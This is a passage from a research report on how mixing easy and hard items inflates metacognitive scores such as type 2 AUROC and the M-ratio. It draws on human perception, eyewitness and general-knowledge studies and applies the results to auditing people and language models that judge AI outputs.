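Rahnev and Fleming defend the single-level baseline in four steps:

1. A person's score depends on both their own ability and the mixture of items.
2. In an extreme mixture, such as zero and full contrast, everyone gives the same ratings. The score then reflects the mixture and hides any differences between people.
3. Milder mixtures do the same to a smaller degree, and if each person gets a different mixture, this contaminates the scores further.
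4. Performance at a single difficulty level should therefore follow a person's own ability more closely, which makes it the best baseline.

They state the conclusion as a belief, and their experiment doesn't test it. A test would need a separate measure of metacognitive ability to compare with both scores.

The score depends on the items even when they are all at one difficulty level, since easier levels give higher scores. Researchers who don't mix levels therefore still have to choose a level or correct for it.

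The claim about extreme mixtures is also right, at least for zero and full contrast, but any test that is too easy gives everyone the same high score. Every adult would get full marks on a vocabulary test with only words like "dog" and "house", and that wouldn't mean vocabulary isn't a real ability. Using a single contrast level can also remove all differences in expected scores. If every trial has zero contrast, everyone's expected AUROC is 0.5.

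Milder mixtures would make people look alike only if everyone were about equally good at recognising difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming didn't check this. Their single-contrast scores varied more, as the argument predicts, but those scores also came from fewer trials.

Staircase experiments give people different mixtures of easy and hard items, which is a problem. One remedy is to give everyone the same items, which could still range from easy to hard. This wouldn't make the mixtures identical, since an item that is hard for one rater may be easy for another, but it would remove the differences that the staircase creates.

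The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that metacognitive ability means telling right answers from wrong ones when the items themselves give no clue. This is a definition, and there is good reason to adopt it, because a confidence rating is supposed to be a judgement about one's own answer. When items have either zero or full contrast, the experimenter could predict every rating from the contrast alone, without seeing the participant's answers.

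### Why recognising hard items is useful

The source of the information may not matter to someone who has to act on the ratings. Suppose a supervisor has time to recheck half of the 1,000 items in the 55%/95% pool, which contains 250 wrong answers. The 500 items with low ratings include 225 of the wrong answers, while a random half would include about 125. If all the items were equally difficult and accuracy were still 75%, even an ideal observer's 500 lowest ratings would include only about 185 of the 250 errors.

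Data from eyewitness research support the same argument. Lindsay, Read and Sharma (1998), in *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification*, argued that most experiments underestimate how well a witness's confidence indicates accuracy, because all participants see the culprit under similar conditions. Real witnesses range from people who glimpsed a stranger to people who talked to him for several minutes. In their experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.36 within the four viewing conditions and was 0.59 when they combined the conditions.

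Lindsay, Nilsen and Read (2000), in *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses' Versus Investigators' Confidence*, repeated the test with 144 student witnesses. Half watched a three-minute video showing a young man from several angles and saw a lineup immediately afterwards. The others watched a ten-second video while concentrating on the location, then did another task and described the location before seeing the lineup. Each lineup had eight photos and might or might not include the man.

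Witnesses with the good view were right 85% of the time and had an average confidence of 7.6 on an 11-point scale. With the poor view, these figures were 33% and 4.1. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the good view, 0.26 with the poor view and 0.55 overall. The published counts also allow a calculation of the type 2 AUROC, pair by pair:

| Right witness had | Wrong witness had | Share of pairs | Chance that the right witness was more confident |
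|---|---|---|---|
| Good view | Poor view | 58% | 0.92 |
| Poor view | Poor view | 23% | 0.65 |
| Good view | Good view | 13% | 0.79 |
| Poor view | Good view | 5% | 0.46 |
| **All pairs** | | | **0.82** |

Among pairs of witnesses who had the same view of the man, the AUROC is 0.71. The pooled AUROC of 0.82 comes mostly from comparing witnesses who saw him well with witnesses who didn't.

Lindsay and colleagues deny that this is a statistical artefact. They point out that combining groups doesn't automatically strengthen a correlation. Men and women differ in height, for example, but combining them won't strengthen a correlation between height and eye colour if blue eyes are equally common in both. The correlation rises in their data because a good view improves both accuracy and confidence. If real witnesses' views differ in the same way, the pooled correlation is the relevant one for deciding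 which witnesses to believe.

In practice, that figure depends on the real mixture of viewing conditions, which we can't learn from an experiment with two equal groups. Lindsay and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy ranged only from 17% to 55% and the pooled correlation was 0.20. They also limit their claim to confidence that witnesses state soon after the event in an unbiased test, since later conversations and feedback can change how confident witnesses are. Wixted and Wells (2017) similarly focus on initial memory tests with fair lineups and no influence from the person running the test.

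The eyewitness results don't show how well any particular person knows their own errors, because each witness made only one decision. A witness with a poor view who says "3" may simply know that ten seconds wasn't long enough. This is useful to the police, but they could also learn it by asking how long the witness saw the man.

Confidence predicted accuracy even after accounting for the viewing condition. In a regression that included both, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of being right by 1.46. The regression also included ratings from 144 other students, who each questioned one witness without knowing which video the witness had seen. Their ratings correlated with the witness's accuracy at only 0.38 overall and did not significantly improve the prediction beyond confidence and viewing condition.

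### Recognising difficulty without making an error

People can tell that a task is hard before they attempt it. Lee, de Gardelle and Mamassian (2021), in *Global visual confidence*, showed this with 50 people who saw two sets of striped patches, each tilted slightly to one side of a marked direction. One set was easier to judge than the other. The researchers aimed for accuracies of 69% and 77% on the two sets in one version of the experiment, 64% and 78% in another, and 61% and 82% in a third.

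Before judging any patches, participants chose the set in which they thought they would be more likely to judge a random patch correctly. Their average d' for choosing the easier set was 0.53, which means they chose it roughly 60% to 65% of the time. They did better when the sets contained more patches.

Lee and colleagues call this metacognitive sensitivity. In this report's terms it is difficulty tracking, because participants hadn't given an answer and so had no error to detect. Another 20 people judged every patch before choosing between the sets, and their average d' was about the same, at 0.51. The researchers caution that the similar scores don't prove that answering first makes no difference, because the two experiments differed in other ways. People in the second experiment tended to choose the set in which they had given more right answers, but this was usually also the easier set,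 so the result doesn't show that they had noticed their errors.

The experiment also bears on the claim that mixtures make people look alike. The d' values of the first 50 participants had a standard deviation of 0.50, almost as large as their mean. Chance alone would probably produce a standard deviation of 0.2 or less, and the different accuracy gaps in the three versions would add some. The remaining variation suggests that people differ in how well they recognise difficulty when it isn't obvious. A moderately mixed pool could therefore reveal differences between people that a single difficulty level can't.

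Detecting one's own errors requires information about a particular answer. Suppose a rater checks two equally difficult AI outputs and misreads a sentence in one of them. Knowing how hard the outputs are doesn't help the rater find that mistake. They would need to notice something about their own reading, such as a vague impression or a detail that didn't fit. An ideal observer at a single difficulty level relies on this kind of information, which no one could get from the item alone.

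### What other people's results can predict

One way to test for private information of this kind is to compare a person's predictions about themselves with predictions from other people's results. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) did this in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, with 168 students who could not recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Chile. The students compared the questions a few at a time and said which answers they would be more likely to recognise. Psychologists call this sense that an answer is somewhere in memory a "feeling of knowing".

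The students then took one of four tests on the same questions. Two groups chose the answer from four or eight options. A third group saw the answers and tried to recall them afterwards, and a fourth had to identify an answer that flashed up briefly. Nelson and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the results using gamma, which they converted into the chance of ranking two questions in the right order.

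| Prediction from | Gamma | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people had recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

A stranger with a list of how many people knew each answer could therefore predict a student's results better than the student could. This advantage was significant overall, but it came from the two multiple-choice groups and was practically zero in the group that relearned the answers. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a "mind reader" could likewise predict what is in someone's memory from what is in most people's.

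A good score is not enough to show that a person has special access to their own state. If a list of item difficulties can produce the same score, the person might have used only the information in that list. In the 55%/95% pool, for example, anyone who knows which items are easy can match the sorting rater's score without knowing anything about the rater.

A person whose score is no better than the list's may still have private information but combine it badly with what everyone knows. Nelson and colleagues tested for such information by looking at pairs of questions that were about equally hard for other people. On these pairs, gamma was 0.34 for the students' own feeling of knowing and 0.08 for the small remaining differences in group difficulty. Only 75 students had usable pairs, but the advantage of their own predictions was statistically significant, so they did know something about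 themselves that the list couldn't supply.

Some of this could still be knowledge of difficulty. A student who has taken a geography course may know that capitals are easier for them than for most people. Matching questions on group difficulty doesn't remove these personal differences, so the result shows self-knowledge but not that people can detect errors among items that are equally hard for them. The task couldn't show error detection anyway, because the students already knew they had failed to recall the answers and were predicting a later test.

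The students also made little use of group difficulty. It correlated at 0.19 with their feeling of knowing, even though it was the best predictor of their results. Recognising which items are hard was not trivial for them, whereas it is with zero and full contrast. Inconsistent judgements don't explain the low correlation, because the students gave the same answer in 83% of the comparisons they repeated. Their feeling of knowing was more strongly related to what other people felt they knew (0.41) than to their own results.

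### When most people get an item wrong

Shared impressions can be misleading. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008), 41 students answered 105 two-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included questions that tempt people into the wrong answer. He then divided the questions into three groups: those that a significant majority answered correctly, those that a significant majority answered incorrectly, and those with no significant majority either way.

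On the 35 questions that most students got right, students were more confident when they were right (gamma = 0.47). On the 13 that most got wrong, students who chose the right answer tended to be less confident (gamma = −0.24). On the 57 questions without a clear majority, gamma was 0.04. Students with above-average knowledge showed the same reversal.

Koriat concludes that confidence in an answer is related to how widely people share it, and only indirectly to whether it is true. In *The self-consistency model of subjective confidence* (2012), he proposes that people think of several considerations, choose the answer that most of these considerations favour, and are more confident when the considerations agree. Because people draw on similar considerations, the popular answer also feels more certain to each person who chooses it.

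A simplified version shows how this can reverse the relation. Suppose a person thinks of three considerations, each with a 70% chance of favouring the popular answer. They choose whichever answer at least two considerations favour, which is the popular one 78% of the time, and give a high rating only when all three agree. They give a high rating to 44% of their popular answers (0.343/0.784) and 12.5% of their unpopular ones (0.027/0.216).

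If the popular answer is right, these are the type 2 hit and false alarm rates, and the AUROC is 0.66. If it is wrong, the two rates change places and the AUROC is 0.34. The person's way of thinking is identical in both cases, but the score depends on how many misleading questions the pool contains:

| Share of misleading questions | Accuracy | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 0.66 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.57 |
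| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 22% | 0.34 |

The students' behaviour fits this explanation. When they answered the questions a second time, they repeated 86% of the answers that most people had chosen and 77% of the others. They had been more confident in the answers they later repeated (72.5%) than in those they changed (56.4%). But they also chose popular answers faster, so the results don't show which cue people relied on.

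Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, found the reversal in all 16 experiments he examined, which covered general knowledge, memory, visual judgements and predictions of what other people would choose. In a further experiment, 120 students judged a balanced set of items from five tasks:

| Items | Accuracy | Average confidence | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 that most people got right | 68.6% | 70.0% | 0.600 |
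| 62 that most people got wrong | 31.0% | 69.8% | 0.432 |
| All 124 | 49.8% | 69.9% | 0.516 |

Average confidence was nearly the same for both sets, although accuracy differed by almost 38 percentage points. Confidence was lowest on items that about half the students answered correctly, and it rose as that share increased or decreased. The students could recognise questions that divided opinion but not those that misled nearly everyone. So difficulty tracking can fail on the items where a warning would be most useful, such as a false but convincing AI output that most raters accept.

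These results also complicate the single-level baseline. In the simplified model, the same person scores 0.66 on straightforward questions and 0.34 on misleading ones, although each set has a single difficulty level, so neither score is a pure measure of ability. The problem is much smaller in contrast experiments like Rahnev and Fleming's, where a stronger stimulus normally points to the right answer.

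### How to choose a representative sample

If the make-up of the item pool can change even the sign of the relation, researchers need a way to decide which items to include. Koriat reports that Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 for sampling items at random from the environment in which people normally make such judgements. People learn which cues work there, such as that a city with a famous football team is usually larger than one without. Researchers who pick questions by hand tend to choose tricky ones on which such cues fail.

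Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared hand-picked questions with randomly sampled ones. In their first experiment, accuracy was 52.9% on the hand-picked questions and 71.7% on the random ones, and in the second, 56.2% and 75.3%. People were clearly overconfident on the hand-picked questions but not on the random ones.

Koriat accepts their argument about bias but objects that a representative sample makes people look better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the popular answer is usually right in everyday life, confidence that follows popularity will usually follow accuracy too. When he scored an earlier task with randomly selected items, people got 78.9% right and had an AUROC of 0.674, well above the 0.516 for the balanced set. The higher accuracy alone would account for some of that difference.

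Which sample is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. A balanced set shows that people have no general ability to sense the truth of an answer, but half of its items are misleading, a proportion rare in ordinary life. Koriat (2008) acknowledges that the overall correlation in such a selected set probably gives little information about the real world. A random sample better indicates how informative confidence will be in practice, as long as the environment stays the same.

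A random sample also requires a list to draw from, and general knowledge has no equivalent to a list of all the cities in a country. For AI outputs, the nearest equivalent would be the outputs a rater will have to check. A random sample of these will almost always contain several difficulty levels, so following Gigerenzer's advice means accepting the mixture that Rahnev and Fleming want to remove.

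### Which score answers which question

The two recommendations conflict only if a single number has to serve every purpose. A rater's confidence can help in several ways, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Question | Score or comparison |
|---|---|
| How well will the ratings identify wrong answers in this kind of work? | Pooled AUROC on a representative sample |
| Can the rater tell right answers from wrong ones when the items are equally hard? | AUROC within each difficulty level |
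| Does the rater recognise hard items? | Average confidence compared with accuracy across levels |
| Does the rater know anything that the items alone don't reveal? | The rater's confidence compared with predictions from other people's results |
| Will low confidence give warning of errors that most people make? | A separate AUROC for items that most people get wrong |

A pooled score is inflated when it is used to measure whether a rater can tell right from wrong answers among items of similar difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming are interested in that ability, and their data show that the error can be substantial. The pooled score isn't inflated as a measure of how well the ratings pick out errors across the whole set, and a within-level score would underestimate how useful they are for that purpose. For example, a supervisor who uses the ratings to choose 500 items to recheck may find 225 errors,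 even though the rater couldn't tell right from wrong answers among the hard items.

The answer changes if the supervisor already knows which items are hard, perhaps because other raters have judged them. The supervisor can then select those 500 items without this rater's confidence ratings. The ratings would help only by showing which hard items to check first, and for the rater who only sorts items by difficulty, they would do this no better than chance.

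## What mixed item pools do to audits of people and models that judge AI outputs

In an audit, a rater (a person or a language model) marks each AI output "correct" or "incorrect" and gives a confidence rating. The auditor, who already knows which outputs are correct, checks the verdicts and scores how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

Because the verdict is a two-choice task, the auditor can calculate meta-d' and the M-ratio as well as the type 2 AUROC. These calculations need the verdict and the confidence as separate values. Some studies ask only how likely an output is to be correct, so the auditor has to convert a reply of 5% into a verdict of "incorrect" with 95% confidence. An AUROC calculated from the raw replies would measure performance on the type 1 task instead. For an ideal observer who gets 75% right on items of one difficulty level, the AUROC would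 then be 0.83 instead of 0.71.

In one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a scale of this kind to ask 11 language models how likely each of 2,000 ready-made answers was to be correct. Half the answers were true and half were deliberately false. The models tended to give probabilities that were too high, but this doesn't show whether they were more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones.

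Most studies of models' confidence test models on answering questions, not on judging outputs. The M-ratio doesn't apply to open-ended questions, and Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, withdrew the M-ratios from an earlier version for this reason. A model that names a capital city isn't choosing between two categories, so it has no d'. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories doesn't help, because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, and their ratio stays close to 1 regardless of the model's knowledge.

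### How the item pool decides which rater looks better

Suppose an auditor compares three raters who are equally accurate:

- **Difficulty only:** this is the earlier rater who gives high confidence to every easy item and low confidence to every hard one.
- **Errors only:** this rater gives high confidence to 60% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the difficulty.
- **Both:** this rater places every easy item above every hard one and has an AUROC of 0.65 within each level.

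Their AUROCs depend on which items the auditor happens to use:

| Item pool | Accuracy | Difficulty only | Errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items at 75% | 75% | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Half at 55%, half at 95% | 75% | 0.767 | 0.650 | 0.826 |
| Nine in ten at 55%, the rest at 95% | 59% | 0.574 | 0.650 | 0.699 |

If the first rater gets the half-and-half pool and the second gets uniform items, the first looks much better, scoring 0.767 against 0.650. The first rater would have scored 0.500 on the uniform items. The M-ratio makes the comparison worse, at 1.8 for the first rater and 0.94 for the second on the half-and-half pool.

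A score from one pool is also a poor guide to scores on a harder one. When nine items in ten are hard, the first rater's AUROC drops to 0.574, although the rater treats every item as before. The M-ratio instead doubles to 3.7, because d' has fallen to 0.46, well below the minimum of 1 that Rahnev recommends.

The harder pool also changes which rater is more useful. Suppose a supervisor can recheck 500 of 1,000 items and starts with those that have low ratings. On average, the supervisor finds this many wrong verdicts:

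| Item pool | Wrong verdicts in total | Found at random | Found with "difficulty only" | Found with "errors only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 55%, half at 95% | 250 | 125 | 225 | 179 |
| Nine in ten at 55%, the rest at 95% | 410 | 205 | 225 | 274 |

An auditor who used the half-and-half pool would correctly choose the first rater for similar work. If that rater then moved to a queue of mostly hard cases, the ratings would be barely better than random selection, and the second rater would have been the better choice.

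Raters often judge different mixes of items. An organisation might give new staff a mixture of easy and difficult outputs and send only difficult ones to a specialist. If the specialist judges 55% of those correctly, their AUROC can't exceed 0.54 even if they use the evidence perfectly. A new colleague with a mixed queue can reach 0.767 without being able to tell their correct judgments from their errors among items of similar difficulty. The mix can also change while raters' assignments stay the same, for example if a new version of the AI system makes fewer obvious mistakes but about as many subtle ones.

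Giving everyone the same mixed pool removes the unfairness but can still hide the difference the auditor cares about. In the half-and-half pool, the "both" rater scores only 0.06 more than the "difficulty only" rater, who has no within-level sensitivity. With 200 items per rater, a gap that small can easily arise by chance. The "errors only" rater scores 0.18 less than the "both" rater, although the two are equally good at spotting their errors within a level.

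### People who judge AI answers

Steyvers and Peters (2025) argue in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that people can use AI advice well only if the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When people check the answers themselves, their own confidence likewise needs to separate their right judgments from their wrong ones.

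*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that come close to an audit. Participants read language models' answers with explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was much larger for the participants' judgements than for the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants trusted the answers too much, often giving very high ratings to answers that were much less reliable.

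These results show how closely confidence matched accuracy. They don't show how well people told right answers from wrong ones, or how much of that ability came from recognising hard questions.

No study appears to have measured metacognitive inflation in people who check AI outputs. The claim that it affects them is inferred from perception experiments and the arithmetic of mixed pools, which applies to any rater whose accuracy and confidence both vary with difficulty. AI outputs surely vary more in how hard they are to judge than the stimulus contrasts in a staircase procedure do.

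It is less certain how closely people's confidence follows that difficulty. Participants in a contrast experiment can see that a patch is faint, but a rater may have no such cue when a false answer is fluent and convincing. Koriat's results suggest that confidence can then be high on items that most people get wrong. If people also give high ratings to most AI answers, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, many pairs will tie, which limits inflation. Inflation in an audit could therefore be much larger than the rise of 0.034 in Rahnev and Fleming's staircase data, or close to zero.

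### How closely models' confidence follows difficulty

Researchers have measured some of these links directly in models. Michael and colleagues built a test in which difficulty varies while the kind of question stays the same. A model gets a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables.

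| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, so Michael and colleagues conclude that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a weak response can inflate it as much as a strong one. If a model gave every question the average rating for its difficulty level, its AUROC on equal numbers of the hardest and easiest questions would be 0.91, despite having no sensitivity within either level.

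The five reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty much more closely than that of the six other models. Its average correlation with the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models' pooled scores should therefore be more prone to inflation on a test like this, where difficulty can be judged from the question itself.

Medical questions gave a different result. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 models, most from 2024, on 300 exam questions. For six of the models, it also compared results by question difficulty. Their accuracy fell on questions that fewer human test-takers had answered correctly, but their confidence hardly changed. The highest AUROC among all the models was 0.626. Mixed difficulty therefore can't have raised these scores much.

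The seven small models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* fall between these cases. Difficulty and confidence had a correlation of 0.50, but confidence here is the average rating of all seven models, and averaging removes much of the randomness in individual ratings. A single model's confidence probably followed difficulty less closely, especially since its ratings hardly varied.

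An auditor can't simply take difficulty levels for a model from human results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions that students had already answered in field tests. On a medical licensing exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. A pool that mixes easy and hard items for people may therefore be almost uniform in difficulty for a model.

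Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate each question's difficulty and checked whether the estimates were higher for questions the models had got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67. The researchers call this a lack of introspection, but the test measures introspection poorly because the models saw the correct answer and had to estimate difficulty for students. A good estimate needn't match the models' own errors.

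### What pooled scores for models contain

In Cacioli's study, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered factual questions over 224,000 trials. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer. On one set of 5,000 trivia questions, the AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.85.

In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli reports how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence removes. The score is 0 if confidence says nothing about correctness and approaches 1 if it settles the matter. Cacioli gives this score for the whole pool and for six subject areas, which makes it possible to compare the pool with a simple average of the areas:

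| Model | Whole pool | Average of six areas | Lowest and highest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 and 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.14 and 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 and 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 and 0.28 |

Combining the subject areas hardly changed the scores, but this isn't evidence against inflation. Each area contains both easy and hard questions, so its own score can already be inflated. The "difficulty only" rater would get 0.21 on the half-and-half pool, the same as Mistral, so this measure doesn't remove the problem either.

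A pooled score can mislead because scores differ between areas. Science and technology had the lowest score for all four models. Someone who relied on Gemma's pooled score of 0.15 for science questions would expect its confidence to be about twice as informative as it was.

Cacioli's corrections to the paper also show how much an audit depends on accurate scoring. The original scoring program often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli fixed this, Mistral dropped from first to third in the ranking of how informative each model's confidence was.

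Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used two-choice tasks, for which the M-ratio is suitable. Three models classified sentences and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each M-ratio comes from 10,000 or 20,000 sentences:

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
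| Spoken or written source | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Whether "the" is missing | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Servajean and Servajean make a good case for the M-ratio over the AUROC when type 1 sensitivity differs. Across models and tasks, the AUROC largely followed d', with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral had on spoken and written sentences (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio.

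Their analysis, however, fits one d' to all the sentences in a task, easy and hard together. The sentences come from existing collections of natural language, so they almost certainly differ in difficulty. In a mixed pool, meta-d' and the M-ratio control only for the overall level of type 1 sensitivity, so they don't isolate metacognition, although the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes them as doing so.

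In the sentiment task, a small share of hard sentences would be enough to produce scores as high as GPT-5's. With a d' of 3.24, GPT-5 got about 94% of the sentences right, and its AUROC was 0.874. Suppose a tenth of the sentences were hard, with 55% accuracy, and the rest were easy, with 99%. A rater whose confidence depended only on whether a sentence was hard or easy would have about the same overall accuracy as GPT-5, an AUROC of 0.89 and an M-ratio of 1.3. GPT-5's M-ratio was lower, at 0.86, so it can't have sorted such a pool perfectly, but much of its score could still come from recognising hard sentences.

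### Several answers to the same question

Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement of inflation in models, because each model answered every question many times. All of a model's answers to one question have the same chance of being right, so each question is its own difficulty level. For each pair of one right and one wrong answer, the researchers checked which had the higher certainty. These are the results for the certainty measure with the highest pooled AUROC, averaged over three sets of questions:

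| Model | All answers pooled | Answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.58** |

Both columns compare single answers, so the difference between them doesn't come from averaging, which weakened the earlier comparison. On average, 99% of the pairs contain answers to two different questions, and these pairs almost completely determine the pooled score. In an ordinary audit, the rater judges each output once, so every pair compares two different items and the second column can't be computed.

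Gemma 4-26B appears clearly better than GPT-OSS-20B on the pooled score, but not when the score compares only answers to the same question. Gemma's certainty separated easy questions from hard ones but did not help in choosing between its answers to the same question.

The average of 0.58 doesn't measure insight perfectly either. Questions that a model gets right about half the time produce the most pairs, and right and wrong answers to those questions may be especially hard to tell apart. The results also come from models solving problems, with certainty calculated from word probabilities. A model that judges other systems' outputs and states its confidence might behave differently.

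Other work confirms that a model's confidence gives some information about which of its responses to the same question is right. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, compared pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong. The larger the difference in confidence, the more often the model gave the higher confidence to the right response.

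The difficulty information is useful in itself. Zhou and colleagues used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to decide how many answers a model should generate before taking a majority vote. This cut generated text by 82% compared with always generating 256 answers, while accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than another model does

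Researchers have run tests like the one by Nelson and colleagues on language models, with a second model in place of the other people. If the second model predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does, the first model's predictions may reflect only how hard the questions are.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports such a test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The researchers trained each model to predict whether its own answers and the other's were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A stronger model might do this by knowing the right answer, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the predicting model the response. They still found little sign of special self-knowledge.

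Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked at the models' internal activity instead of their stated predictions. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activity as it processed the question or another model's. Across all the questions, another model's activity was about as useful as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics.

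The researchers suspected that shared difficulty was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a sign that one would fail was usually a sign that the other would too. They repeated the comparison using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and question set, but no advantage on mathematics questions.

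This resembles Nelson and colleagues' result for students. The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because, on these questions, any information the second model's activity carries about its own success pushes predictions in the wrong direction. The activity is also recorded before the model answers, so it can show that a model recognises which facts it knows, but not that it notices an error in a particular answer.

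*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to predict when a model will make something up. Much of the apparent success came from features of the question. After the researchers controlled for these features, the model's own awareness contributed much less than earlier reports had suggested.

The best evidence for special self-knowledge comes from a different task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more in predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. But this doesn't show that a model can tell whether its answers are right, because it could describe its reasoning accurately and still not notice that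 the reasoning is wrong.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.75 after researchers trained models to judge whether they could answer a question. The models may have become better at detecting their own errors, or they may have learned which kinds of question they usually get wrong. Either change would raise a pooled AUROC, so a higher score after training doesn't show which one occurred.

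## How to design and analyse around mixed difficulty

An auditor can deal with mixed difficulty before collecting ratings, by controlling which items each rater sees, or afterwards, by changing which answers the analysis compares. Controlling the items is cleaner but often impractical with AI outputs. Correcting for it afterwards requires data with many errors, several raters per item, or a model of how people form confidence.

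### Controlling the items

Rahnev and Fleming call a single difficulty level the gold standard. In a contrast experiment, the researcher first finds the contrast at which a person gets, say, 75% right, and then shows only that contrast. This measurement is never exact, so one person may score 70% and another 80%. Rahnev and Fleming would usually accept these differences and adjust for them with the M-ratio instead of running a staircase throughout.

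Researchers can't adjust the difficulty of AI outputs directly, as they can by changing the contrast of a visual stimulus. The nearest equivalent is to have pilot raters judge a large set of outputs and keep those that about 75% of them judge correctly, which takes many raters. If six out of eight are right about an output, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 35% to 97%, and with 30 out of 40 it still runs from 59% to 87%. An output that 75% of raters get right may also be obvious to most of them and nearly impossible for those who don't know the programming language, in which case no individual rater has a 75% chance of judging it correctly.

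If a staircase is necessary, Rahnev and Fleming recommend very small steps, which may add only negligible variation. They think such a staircase could help with patients, who may not manage a long training period, by offsetting the effects of learning and distraction. But they suspect it would usually still add more variation than it removes. They did not compare step sizes, so there is no tested value to recommend.

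They also advise a long practice period and enough rest, so that accuracy drifts less during the test, though this takes more time. Because practice can itself lower the M-ratio, as it did in the training experiments by Bang and colleagues, all participants should get the same amount of practice.

Giving every rater the same items is the most practical design for an audit. It also provides several judgements of each item, which some of the later corrections require, but it doesn't lower anyone's inflated score.

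### Scoring each level separately

When a pool contains several difficulty levels, Rahnev and Fleming recommend scoring each one separately and averaging the results. In the 55%/95% example, the rater who only sorts items by difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 on both the hard and the easy items, so the average is 0.5, compared with 0.767 for the whole pool.

For a rater with some within-level sensitivity, the result depends on how the auditor weights the levels. The observer who uses only the evidence has an AUROC of 0.54 on the hard items and 0.92 on the easy ones, which gives four possible averages:

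| Weighting | Weight of the easy items | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both levels equally | 50% | 0.73 |
| By number of right answers | 63% | 0.78 |
| By number of wrong answers | 10% | 0.58 |
| By number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer | 16% | 0.60 |

None of these is wrong, but if an auditor reports "the within-level AUROC" without the weights, the figure could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.78. Weighting by right answers gives a higher score than the whole pool's 0.733, because it is much easier to tell right answers from wrong ones at the easy level.

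Medical statisticians have a method for the same problem. If older men have both higher levels of a blood marker and more cancer, pooling all ages makes the marker look more accurate than it is among men of the same age. Janes and Pepe, in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, propose a covariate-adjusted ROC curve and use it to measure how well prostate-specific antigen detects prostate cancer after adjusting for age. The adjusted curve is a weighted average of the curves for each age, so if the marker works equally well at every age, it is the same as the curve for any one age.

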